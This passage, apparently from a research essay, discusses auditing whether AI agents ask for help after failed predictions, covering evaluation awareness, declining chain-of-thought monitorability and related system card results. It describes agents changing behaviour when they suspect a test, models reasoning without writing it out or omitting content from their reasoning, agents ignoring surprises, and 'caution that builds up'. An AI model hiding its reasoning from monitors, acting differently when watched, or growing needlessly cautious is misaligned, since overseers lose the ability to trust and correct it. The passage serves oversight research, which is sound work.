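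If an agent suspects a test in all three arms, the effect of that suspicion may largely cancel when the auditor compares them. The greater danger is that the missing rows reveal the test's purpose. The agent would then ask more often only in the surprise arm, and the auditor would mistake this for sensitivity to errors. An agent that wrongly guessed that the auditor was testing its independence might ask less than it would in real use.

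An auditor could avoid this problem by starting from real records. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI takes de-identified conversations from a recent deployment and has a new model continue them. An auditor could similarly copy real runs up to the point where a prediction failed, then edit the result in half of the copies so that the prediction came true. The audit would still compare matched runs, but the surprises would have occurred naturally. The auditor would have to simulate the agent's tools from that point on, and a poor simulation could reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

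Outside auditors may not have access to such records. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines public conversations as a substitute. For this audit, those conversations would have to include the commands an agent ran and their output, since a chat without them contains few predictions to check.

### Written reasoning as evidence

The Claude incidents showed how misleading an agent's written reasoning can be about whether it noticed a surprise, and such reasoning is becoming weaker evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are declining. The technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some are declining faster than the institute expected.

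The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that the institute found GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing out any working, including ones that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that can do this could easily compare 7,200 with 10,000, decide that the gap doesn't matter and never mention it. If an agent doesn't mention a surprise, that is therefore poor evidence that it overlooked it. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often they leave content out without being told to.

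OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that the trend will continue. Better basic training and some design changes make models better at reasoning without writing it down, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can give them more control over what they write.

The three-arm experiment is less exposed to this problem because anyone can count requests. The auditor needs the agent's reasoning only to explain the result, for example to distinguish an agent that missed the surprise from one that noticed it and carried on. Evidence from inside the model might eventually explain it better. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic already uses such evidence to judge whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice, and found that it did in 43% of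 audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how those choices changed, which is also what an auditor of help requests would most need to know.

### What developers and outside assessors report

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, cover some related behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 summarises how often the model refuses malicious requests as an agent, how often it assists with legitimate security work, and how well it resists instructions hidden in the material it reads. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions outside testing by METR of the models' ability to speed up AI research. None of these results measures how often a model asks for help after a failed prediction, so an agent could do well on all of them and still ignore 2,800 missing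 rows.

Hsu and Arnesen's tests come closer, but their success rates cover several kinds of response to a warning or obstacle, and asking for help is only one of them. OpenAI has started to track the gap Hsu and Arnesen found between tests and real use. After pausing internal use of a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI also built tests from the failures it had observed, and found that improvement on those tests led to safer behaviour in deployment. Such tests would suit help requests well, because a real incident includes a natural surprise and gives some evidence of whether help was needed.

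Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, lists "caution that builds up" among the patterns specific to its newest models. Caution could build up because predictions have failed, the run has been long, or the agent has met many warnings. To find out which, a developer could run the three-arm experiment at several points in a long task. If the control arm's request rate rose as fast as the surprise arm's, the length of the run would be the more likely cause.
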